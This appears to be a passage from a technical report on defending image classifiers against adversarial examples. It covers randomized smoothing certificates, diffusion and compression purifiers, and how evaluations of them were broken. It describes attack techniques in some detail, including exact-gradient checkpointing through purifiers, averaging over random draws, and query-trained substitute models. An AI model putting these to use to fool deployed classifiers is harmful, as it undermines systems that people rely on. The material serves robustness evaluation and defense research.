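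Whether this helps depends on what the attacker's budget limits. If the attacker can change every pixel by 8/255, they can attack all the patches at once with the full budget for each, just as they could raise both pixels in the earlier two-pixel example. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the attacker has to divide it among the parts. The defender gains most if the attacker can reach only one part, such as by placing a sticker on one area of the image or interfering with a single sensor. Gao and colleagues don't test the proposal themselves, but several of the works they cite in support assume an attacker restricted in this kind of way.

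### Randomized smoothing

Gao and colleagues found no evidence that random preprocessing protects against white-box attackers, with one exception, randomized smoothing. This method starts with any classifier f, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, and returns the most likely answer:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is the noise.

Earlier researchers had already proved guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

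R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the answer of g. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst classifier consistent with the measured probabilities. With two classes, this classifier is linear, and its boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the image 0.5 closer still leaves Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%, of the copies on the correct side, and the vote changes only when this share falls to half.

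The proof covers every perturbation within the radius, whatever the attacker's skill or knowledge. It makes no assumptions about f, which can itself be random, so a defender could add the noise and then compress, blur or rebuild the image, and the guarantee would cover the whole process. But the noise must be Gaussian and must be added first, so the proof doesn't cover random crops or swirls by themselves.

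In smoothing, greater invariance to noise means more robustness, since a higher p_A gives a larger radius. This is compatible with the result of Gao and colleagues, because they measure how much the noise adds to an existing classifier, while the certificate measures how robust the finished classifier is. Gao and colleagues' one-number model shows that both can be true. For x = 0.3 and noise centered on zero with σ = 1, 62% of the noisy copies get the answer +1, and the formula gives a radius of 0.3, which is exactly the distance from x to the boundary without noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing any linear classifier with two classes leaves its answers unchanged and certifies exactly the robustness it already had. With a neural network, the vote over noisy copies can also change the answers.

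### How the defender computes a certificate

The defender can't calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count how many get that class.
3. Compute a lower limit for p_A that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, and use 1 minus that limit for p_B.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

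Certifying a prediction with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, while a prediction without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower limit for p_A is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

The network still has to recognize noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Unlike robust accuracy measured by running attacks, it is a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack within that radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The table gives their ImageNet results with the best noise level for each radius.

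| Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

### What the certificate does not cover

These radii are small compared with the usual budgets. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 12. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker who changes all values equally can move each by only a third of an 8-bit step. The same radius also covers larger changes to a few pixels, such as a change of 127/255 to a single value. The guarantee does not extend to rotated or cropped images, which are usually much further from the original in Euclidean distance.

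A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, points out that a confidently wrong classifier gets a certificate that it will stay wrong throughout the neighborhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the certified images that the system also classifies correctly.

An attacker may also be able to make the system abstain, since a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie. On clean ImageNet images with σ = 0.25, the system abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

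### Certified results since 2019

Most progress has come from better classifiers and from removing the noise before classification. The guarantee allows any processing after the noise is added, so the defender can clean the noisy image with a diffusion model instead of retraining the classifier on noisy images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives ImageNet results for this approach. It also tests a version in which a second smoothed network chooses the noise level for each image. That version needs a separate certificate that the chosen level stays the same throughout the neighborhood, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

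| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1.0 for all images | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy has risen from 49% to 64% since 2019. The top row contains a zero because the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ, or 1.6, with the 10,000 copies that Sun and colleagues used. Choosing the noise for each image avoids this sudden drop, but one of the fixed levels does better at every radius in the table, so choosing per image is useful mainly to a defender who doesn't know which radius will matter.

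Smoothing still lowers clean accuracy a lot. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% accuracy for what appears to be the same classifier without noise, 14 points above the best figure in the table.

On CIFAR-10, the standard budget allows each of an image's 3,072 values to change by up to 8/255. Changing all of them by that much gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, so a certified radius of 1.75 covers every perturbation within the budget. The method that chooses the noise for each image certifies 8.83% of images at this radius, while the leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of images correctly under the attacks tested. These figures are a lower bound for one model and an upper bound for another, but the gap shows how much of the robustness that attacks have failed to disprove has yet to be proved by smoothing.

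The diffusion model slightly misjudges the noise, so the cleaned image differs from the original, and the difference grows with σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by training the classifier on the noise patterns that mislead it most, which they find with a search similar to PGD. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is also retraining on transformed images, but here the certificate shows directly whether it has made the system more robust.

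Other researchers try to avoid the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each image, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. For perturbations whose absolute changes add up to at most 3.0, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. The comparison is fair only if the linear approximation is accurate enough, because sampling tests the actual network.

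Lipschitz networks need neither noise nor sampling. Their design ensures that moving the input by a distance r moves the list of scores by at most L · r. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 · L. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.9, the radius is 0.64, the same as in the smoothing example, but computing it takes only one run of the network, and the guarantee is certain. Such networks have been hard to make accurate on large datasets. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

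## Transformations that rebuild the image: purification and learned compression

In randomized smoothing, a diffusion model can remove the added noise before classification, and the certificate still holds. Purification defenses use generative models in a similar way but without a certificate, so the evidence for their robustness is only as strong as the attacks researchers have tried.

A generative model learns what ordinary images look like and can produce new ones. The defender uses it to rebuild the incoming image and classifies the result, hoping that rebuilding keeps the content and removes the perturbation. This presents the attacker with a different problem from rounding or blurring, because the rebuilt image can differ visibly from the original, usually comes out differently each time, and can take a hundred or more runs of a large network to produce. Nearly every step is differentiable,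 so the gradient exists, but computing it takes so much memory and time that many evaluators have settled for approximations.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018 rebuild the image. PixelDefend uses a model that gives the probability of each possible value of a pixel, based on the pixels before it. It moves each pixel in turn to the most probable value within a small range of the original. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. It searches for the z that makes G(z) closest to the incoming image, then classifies G(z).

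PixelDefend can move each pixel only slightly, so the identity function approximates it well. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST and was the one defense that Athalye and colleagues circumvented only partially.

### How DiffPure works

Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known one, DiffPure, in 2022. It works as follows:

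1. Mix the incoming image x with Gaussian noise z, which gives x_T = √a_T · x + √(1 − a_T) · z.
2. Use a network to estimate the noise n(x_t, t) in the current image, subtract a small part of it and add a little fresh noise.
3. Repeat the second step until t reaches zero, and classify the result.

In the version called DDPM, one denoising step computes

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − a_t) · n(x_t, t) ] + σ_t z_t.

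Here α_t is a number slightly below 1 that sets the size of step t, a_t is the product of α₁ through α_t, and σ_t z_t is the fresh noise.

On CIFAR-10, the defender typically uses T = 100 of the 1,000 possible steps. With the standard settings, a_T is about 0.90. The first step shrinks the pixel values by 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, five times the usual budget of 8/255. This noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but the attacker's changes can still add up across the image, as they did in the linear classifier with 10,000 pixels. Adding more noise would hide more of the perturbation, but the model might rebuild a picture of something else.

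### Getting a gradient through a hundred steps

To compute a gradient, backpropagation needs the values that each layer produced in the forward pass, so backpropagating through a purifier that runs its network 100 times takes about 100 times the memory of a single run. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured this on a purifier with 1,500 steps. With a single CIFAR-10 image, ordinary backpropagation ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps.

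The original evaluation of DiffPure used the adjoint method to compute gradients without storing the intermediate images. The method treats denoising as a differential equation and recovers those images by solving a second equation backward in time. It needs little memory, but the recovered images are slightly inaccurate, and so is the gradient.

Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed their attack through a purifier with fewer, longer denoising steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fit in memory. Räber and colleagues used a similar shortcut against a defense that compresses each image with JPEG 50 times in a row. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the defense kept 67.92% accuracy when the attack was computed through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when it was computed through one. The extra rounds had hidden the gradient without removing much more of the perturbation.

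Three later attacks changed what the attacker optimizes. DiffAttack adds a loss that pushes the intermediate images away from a faithful reconstruction, and processes the denoising steps in segments to save memory. DiffHammer replaces EOT with a different way of combining the random draws. DiffBreak limits a perceptual measure of the difference between images instead of the change to each pixel. Wang and colleagues compared all three as transfer attacks, building the perturbations against a faster purifier and applying them to DiffPure. On ImageNet-type images, the success rates were 60.0% for DiffAttack, 47.2% for DiffHammer and 53.0% for DiffBreak, with a budget of 4/255 for the first two. An attacker with full access to DiffPure might do better.

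MEFA computes the exact gradient with a standard technique called checkpointing. On the forward pass, the attacker saves the image and the noise at every step but discards everything that happened inside the network. On the backward pass, they take the saved images in reverse order, rerun one denoising step at a time and apply the chain rule:

∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t.

The GPU holds only one step's internal values at a time, so its memory use doesn't depend on the number of steps. The saved images and noise go into the computer's ordinary memory. They take up more space as the number of steps grows, but 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image need only about 2.5 megabytes. Rerunning the steps roughly doubles the time.

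### The falling estimates for DiffPure

The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with the same type of classifier in every row. Accuracy on clean images was between 87% and 93%. The first three rows give the figures originally published for each attack, and the last three come from Du and colleagues, who used a fixed set of 510 images.

| Attack | Gradient | Purifications per image in the final test | Accuracy (%) |
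|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, DiffPure's own evaluation | Adjoint method | As published | 70.64 |
| PGD with EOT, Lee and Kim | Ordinary backpropagation | As published | 46.84 |
| DiffAttack | Approximate | As published | 46.88 |
| DiffAttack, tested again | Approximate | 50 | 61.57 |
| MEFA | Exact | 1 | 45.69 |
| MEFA | Exact | 50 | 42.75 |

Most of the drop came in 2023, with better gradients and averaging over random draws. Exact gradients lowered the estimate further, but by less. When Du and colleagues ran Lee and Kim's shortened attack on their own 510 images, it left accuracy at 50.59%, about eight points higher than MEFA did.

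The difference was larger on ImageNet. At 4/255, DiffPure's own evaluation reported 40.93% accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier, while Du and colleagues measured 22% under MEFA, though on only 100 images. With a wider network, the figures were 44.39% and 34%.

### How to count a success

Accuracy under DiffAttack rose from 46.88% to 61.57% when Du and colleagues retested its adversarial images. They attribute this kind of difference to evaluations that count an attack as successful as soon as the defense makes one mistake. Suppose a purifier misclassifies an image in 5% of runs by chance. If an attack checks the image after each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even if the attack has no effect.

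A small experiment by Räber and colleagues shows the effect on real images. They attacked a purifier with nine denoising steps, starting from 64 correctly classified ImageNet images. In the second half of a 100-step attack, the defense classified 28.1% of the images correctly at a typical attack step. Counting only the images it had classified correctly at every attack step so far halves that figure to 14.1%.

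Du and colleagues therefore save the finished adversarial images and test them separately, averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purifications. Averaging also makes the results more repeatable. When they ran the same attack three times on 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image and from 55% to 58% with 50.

Averaging can help either the defense or the attack because, like the majority votes described earlier, it reinforces whichever answer is more common. It raised accuracy on DiffAttack's images from 55.49% to 61.57% but lowered it on MEFA's from 45.69% to 42.75%.

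The right way to measure accuracy depends on how the defender runs purification. If the defender purifies each image only once and attackers can keep trying, an accuracy averaged over 50 purifications overstates the system's safety.

### What happens when the attacker knows the noise

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* measured how much of DiffPure's protection depends on its randomness. In one experiment, the attacker knew the exact noise the purifier would use at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent. The CIFAR-10 attacks used gradients computed through the purifier, and the ImageNet attacks used BPDA.

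| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 67.2 |
| Noise unknown, no averaging | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Noise unknown, with EOT | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Noise known | 23.7 | 29.5 |

A separate study that the paper cites found 16.8% on CIFAR-10 with the randomness controlled in a similar way.

The paper attributes the difference between known and unknown noise to gradient masking and treats only the bottom row as genuine robustness. This standard is too strict for a defender who draws new noise each time, because even a white-box attacker can't know the noise in advance. But a defender who reused the same random seed would lose that advantage.

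Part of the difference comes from weak attacks. Du and colleagues attacked another DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10 using exact gradients, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8/255. They reduced its accuracy to 35.48% without knowing the noise. That is closer to 23.7% than to 59.3%, although the two purifiers are not identical.

### What a diffusion purifier does to the perturbation

*Demystifying* found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images farther from the originals, although the DiffPure paper had described it as recovering the clean image. The average Euclidean distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterward, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

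The purifier can still remove a perturbation, since this requires t(x′) to be close to t(x), but not that either be close to x. The paper tested this by purifying many slightly different versions of an image with the same noise. The versions were about 1.00 from their center before purification and 0.24 afterward. When the noise varied instead, the purified images spread out to a distance of 3.28. For a given draw of noise, the purifier moves the image a long way but brings nearby images closer together.

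More noise brings them even closer. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for an attacker who knows the noise. The middle column shows how much of a small random change remains after purification.

| Noise steps | Share of a random change that remains | Accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7 |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3 |

The middle column is an average over random changes, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. According to the paper, purification mainly shrinks changes that lead away from ordinary images and largely preserves those that lead from one ordinary image to another. An attacker with a good gradient can therefore concentrate on the changes that purification preserves.

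### Why the identity stand-in fails

BPDA with the identity function works poorly against diffusion purifiers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Du and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA, but 41.76% when the same kind of attack used exact gradients.

Wang and colleagues explain this with maps of how each purifier changes a clean image. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG leave it almost unchanged, so t(x) ≈ x holds. Diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. In their transfer tests at 4/255, replacing the gradient of the substitute purifier with the identity lowered the success rate from 94.2% to 77.6% against a mean filter and from 63.6% to 15.8% against DiffPure.

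The maps are only part of the explanation, because BPDA depends on how well it approximates the transformation's derivative, not its output. A transformation that added the same faint pattern to every image would alter clean images too, but its derivative would still be exactly 1. The results on shrinking explain the rest. Using the identity function amounts to assuming that every change passes through the purifier at full strength, so the attacker uses much of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes.

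A trained stand-in did no better in a small test by Räber and colleagues. On 100 ImageNet images at 8/255, accuracy was 69% under the attack and 68% without it. They suspect that the stand-in, which gives only one output per image, could not capture how much the purifier's output varies for the same image.

One kind of purifier turns the identity function into the exact gradient, and the attack still fails. *Stochastic Security* proposed a defense based on an energy function U, a network trained to give low values to ordinary images. Each of its 1,500 steps moves the image downhill and adds noise:

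x_{k+1} = x_k − (η²/2) · ∇U(x_k) + η z_k.

The Jacobian of this step is the identity minus η²/2 times the second derivatives of U. The original network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero and the Jacobian is the identity almost everywhere. As with rounding, all the useful information is in the jumps between the pieces, where the derivative doesn't exist.

Du and colleagues trained a version with smooth curves in place of the corners. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients. The original scored 54.90% under BPDA. The 6.08% was measured only on the smooth version, but the two networks have the same structure and similar clean accuracy, so the original's robustness is also doubtful.

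### NADD: more noise, with a pull toward the input

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the model from rebuilding a different picture, it pulls the image back toward the input during denoising. Each denoising step is a weighted mixture of the diffusion model's own step and a step toward x + u, where x is the incoming image and u is a random vector with a length between 0.75 and 1.0.

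The pull has to stop before purification ends. Without a cutoff, the purifier rebuilt the perturbation along with the picture, so robust accuracy was close to zero. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the corrected image is likely to stay near the input. During an attack, however, the input already contains the perturbation, so the proof doesn't show that the purifier removed it.

Their diffusion model needs fewer than 38 steps, which makes it practical to compute full gradients. The table compares percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD ran for 200 steps with 20 draws per step for the purifiers.

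| Defense | Clean | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 46.84 | 63.06 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16 | 55.82 | 70.47 |
| NADD | 90.22 | 59.52 | 71.09 |
| Best adversarially trained network listed | 87.51 | 66.01 | 63.38 |

NADD is more accurate than the adversarially trained network under AutoAttack but less accurate under PGD. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the lower of the two figures for each defense, which is 59.52% for NADD and 63.38% for the adversarially trained network. NADD's 85.24% accuracy under BPDA is weak evidence of robustness, because BPDA is a weak attack on diffusion purifiers.

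For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training. That figure comes from AutoAttack, which overestimated NADD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 11 points. The claim of a record also depends on which networks they compared. When Räber and colleagues tested eleven leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with PGD at the same budget, accuracy was between 58% and 71%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test attacks tailored to the extra noise and the correction step, which they leave to future work.

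### Compression that invents plausible detail

Learned compression also rebuilds the image, but at much lower cost. One network reduces the image to a compact code, and another reconstructs it. Training minimizes

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism.

The rate is the size of the compressed file. Distortion measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, and realism measures how closely reconstructions as a group resemble natural images. With a high β, the decoder fills in missing detail. For example, if compression discarded the exact texture of a tree's leaves, the decoder generates leaves that look natural but differ from those in the photograph.

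Räber and colleagues argue that this realism makes attacks harder. The invented detail may hide the perturbation, and the classifier receives a natural-looking image without ordinary compression artifacts. They tested MRIC, a single compression model with adjustable realism, with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent under the strongest attack they tried on each defense.

| Compression | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
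|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 5.19 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80 | 26.68 | 12.20 | 2.90 |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.06 | 39.00 | 21.10 | 6.40 |

The comparison with JPEG is uneven because the JPEG figures come from a 100-step attack with a trained stand-in, while the attacks on MRIC ran for ten steps. JPEG also does far worse than MRIC under ten steps of ordinary PGD, but ten steps are very few for an attack on a deep transformation.

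### Is the robustness of realistic compression real?

Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients, does not explain the advantage of realism, partly because high-realism models fail at large budgets. MRIC's 6.40% accuracy at 16/255 does show that its gradient contains useful information, since Hyperprior, whose gradient was no better than noise, lost almost no accuracy at that budget. But a partly useful gradient could be enough for an attack to succeed at 16/255, where many perturbations work, and still be too poor for it to find the few that work at 4/255. The low accuracy at 16/255 therefore doesn't confirm the 39% measured at 4/255.

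Attacks with more steps test a defense better. Räber and colleagues ran such attacks on CRDR, another compressor with adjustable realism, using 5,000 images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
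| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

At 4/255, the high-realism version appeared nearly twice as robust under the ten-step attack as under a longer one. MRIC's 39% was also measured with the ten-step attack. If a longer attack reduced it in the same proportion, about 21% would remain.

The advantage of realism shrinks but doesn't disappear. After 400 steps at 4/255, the high-realism version has 19.22% accuracy and the low-realism version 7.68%. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. The attack leaves 31% of the high-realism version's correct answers intact, compared with 17% for the low-realism version. Accuracy at 4/255 also hardly changed between 200 and 400 steps, so running the same attack for longer would probably not lower it much.

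Räber and colleagues attacked high-realism CRDR with gradients computed at a lower realism setting. With ten steps at 8/255, this reduced accuracy from 23.92% to 21.18%, so the high-realism model's own gradients were not the most useful for the attack. They also found that when the defender compresses an image several times with CRDR, the best attack uses fewer rounds of compression than the defender. They acknowledge that some gradient masking remains.

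A difference in the number of attack steps explains another apparent sign of masking. At 16/255, an attack using a trained stand-in reduced high-realism CRDR's accuracy to 7.98%, while one using exact gradients reduced it to 13.93%. Räber and colleagues suggest that exact gradients become less useful at this budget, but the stand-in attack had ten times as many steps. With 100 steps, the exact-gradient attack reduced accuracy to 2.54%.

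Realistic compression did not help networks that were already robust. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of the eleven adversarially trained networks, accuracy fell for every one, with and without an attack. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the most robust network's accuracy fell from 70.66% to 66.76%. They suggest that compression may discard features these networks rely on.

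## What a higher attack cost is worth

Many of the defenses described so far make adversarial examples slower to find, but the examples still exist within the attacker's perturbation limit. Whether the delay protects anyone depends on which resource limits the attacker and how often the attacker must repeat the search.

### Counting the costs

Most of the computation in a white-box attack goes into gradients. Gao and colleagues measure an attack's strength as the number of PGD steps times the number of random draws per step. The original attacks on random cropping and on resizing and padding used 1,000 steps with 30 draws per step, or 30,000 gradients per image. Attacking a diffusion purifier also takes extra memory, which the attacker can reduce by using more computing time. A black-box attacker needs queries, which may cost money or attract attention. Someone also has to design the attack,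 but only once for each defense.

A prediction takes much less compute than an attack. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, roughly three times the compute of a forward pass alone. An attack with 30,000 gradients therefore takes about as much compute as 90,000 predictions by a defender who classifies one copy of each image. If the defender classifies 500 copies, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments, the same attack takes about as much compute as 180 predictions.

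The defender's advantage is smaller than a ratio of 90,000 suggests, because the defender has to transform every image, including the harmless ones. According to NVIDIA, applying several of BaRT's transformations takes a few hundred milliseconds per image. At 0.3 seconds per image, a service that receives a million images a day would need 83 hours of computing time daily for the transformations. An attacker who runs them 30,000 times to attack one image needs 2.5 hours, plus the time for the backward passes. That is little computation for someone who needs a single adversarial image, but probably too much for someone who needs a new one for each of a million spam messages.

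### A year of computing, or ten seconds instead of one

BaRT's designers consider the amount of computation an attack requires to be an advantage of the defense. In NVIDIA's article, they report that running all their attacks took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, one of the company's multi-GPU servers. They compare this to cryptography, where a system can be secure without being provably unbreakable if breaking it takes more resources than anyone could or would commit.

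Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument in 2018. They write that if attacking one defense takes a second and another takes ten, the robustness "has not increased". They also consider it meaningless to limit the attacker artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand steps.

The year of computing covers a whole research project with hundreds of jobs, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The article doesn't give the number of images, but if the experiments had attacked 50,000 in total, each would have taken about ten minutes. That is slow for a researcher testing a defense on a full dataset, but not for a criminal with one image.

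Athalye and colleagues are right by the usual definition of robustness, which requires that no adversarial example exist within the perturbation budget, however long one would take to find. But their example involves a tenfold increase in the attacker's work. Cryptographers also accept that an attack exists in principle, since anyone could try every key, but they rely on there being too many keys for the search ever to finish. The comparison with cryptography therefore depends on how fast the attacker's work grows as the defender does more.

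### Does the cost grow as it does for a cipher?

Each bit added to a cipher's key doubles the number of possible keys and adds almost no work for the user. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all would take around 10¹⁹ years.

The number of transformation sequences seems to grow similarly. By the formula in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, going from five to ten transformations multiplies the number of possible BaRT sequences by almost two million, while the defender's work only doubles. But as with resizing and padding, an attacker who averages gradients needs only a sample of the sequences, and the size of that sample depends on how much the gradients differ from one sequence to another.

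The tuned defense of Sitawarin and colleagues has 267 trillion possible selections, and the sign of its gradient had a variance of 0.97 across draws. If all pixels behaved alike, the average sign would have a magnitude of √(1 − 0.97), or 0.17. Averaging 32 draws reduces the noise to the same size, √(0.97/32). PGD can use a gradient this noisy because it moves thousands of pixels at once and takes many steps.

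The computation an attack needs could still grow exponentially if every added transformation made the gradients disagree more. Growth of that kind would justify the comparison with a cipher. If each transformation weakened the useful part of the gradient by a fifth relative to the noise, ten would leave 11% of it and twenty would leave 1.2%. The number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of that fraction, so it would rise about 87-fold with ten transformations and 7,500-fold with twenty.

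The defender can't keep adding transformations, because they damage the image for the classifier too. The receiver of an encrypted message can restore it perfectly with a key, but a classifier can't recover the detail lost to a blur or crop, even if it knows which one the defender randomly chose. On CIFAR-10, ten of BaRT's transformations already cut clean accuracy to about half.

Combining transformations increased the number of attack steps only modestly. A 200-step attack largely or fully broke each kind of transformation that Sitawarin and colleagues tested alone, while breaking the full mixture took a better attack and more than 1,000 steps. The number of steps rose by a factor of about five or ten, even though the mixture had vastly more possible sequences of transformations.

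Better attacks can also require much less computation. Attacks that did not average over draws needed only 1,000 gradients against random cropping and 200 against resizing and padding, instead of 30,000, so most of the apparent extra computation came from the attackers' choice of method. There was no such reduction against the noise-based detector. Exact gradients also strengthened the attack on the rebuilt BaRT without additional steps.

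A better algorithm can break a cipher too. Cryptographers trust the standard ciphers because many people have spent years trying to break them and published what they found. BaRT had much less scrutiny. Gao and colleagues note that nobody broke it for three years, which they attribute to its complexity.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Extra work for the attacker matters more when the attacker has no copy of the system. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested several defenses against the Square Attack, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. The attacker could see the model's scores, change each pixel by up to 0.05 (about 13/255) and send 2,500 queries per image.

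One of the defenses, RND, adds a little random noise to every image. A single random change by an attacker often affects the scores only slightly, so even weak noise can hide whether the change helped. Noise this weak would hardly hinder a white-box attacker. In Gao and colleagues' tests, PGD without averaging still worked against noise of 0.25, which is 25 times the weaker of the two settings here.

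Fu and colleagues also tried three adaptive versions of the attack. In the first, the attacker sometimes accepted a change that seemed to weaken the attack. In the second, the attacker did this less and less often as the attack went on. In the third, the attacker switched between lowering and raising the observed loss whenever progress stopped. The table gives the lowest accuracy (in percent) across the standard attack and these three variants, on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network had originally classified correctly.

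| Network | No defense | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6 | 46.4 | 53.1 | 60.9 |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 66.3 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 71.3 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

The noise lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 1.4 to 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 45 to 58 points. This is a far better tradeoff than any transformation in this report achieves against a white-box attacker. But none of the three adaptations involves sending the same image several times and averaging the scores, which is the obvious response to random noise. Averaging ten queries would reduce the noise to about a third. With a limit of 2,500 queries, it would also leave the attacker only 250 different images to try, so the protection depends on whether the defender can enforce the limit.

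The Dashed Line Defense changes the gap between the two highest scores, not the input, so that progress toward a mistake often looks like a setback. With the paper's settings, a true gap of 3.9 appears as 4.53 and a gap of 3.8 as 0.66. An attacker who reaches 3.8 will reject an image with a true gap of 2.8, because it appears as 0.96. Every other gap between 0 and 3.8 also appears larger than 0.66, so the attacker is stuck unless a single change flips the answer.

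Clean accuracy stays the same because the defense never changes the predicted label. Fu and colleagues say that, for the same reason, their defense neither helps nor harms against attacks that use only the label. It also would not stop adversarial images built on another model.

An attacker can also use queries to train such a model. For the strongest attacks in *Beware the Black-Box*, the attacker has some or all of the defender's training images, labels them by querying the defense, and trains a substitute on the labeled images. Labeling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes at least 50,000 queries, but the attacker can then build any number of adversarial images without further queries. If the attacker builds 10,000, those 50,000 queries average five per adversarial image.

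The paper tested nine defenses both in this way and without queries. They included BaRT and Buffer Zones, which combines several networks and fixed input transformations with detection of adversarial images. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. The paper points out another difference from cryptography, where a system that withstands white-box attacks will also withstand black-box ones. A machine learning defense may not, because it may have passed the white-box test only by hiding its gradients.

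### Hidden preprocessing in Gmail

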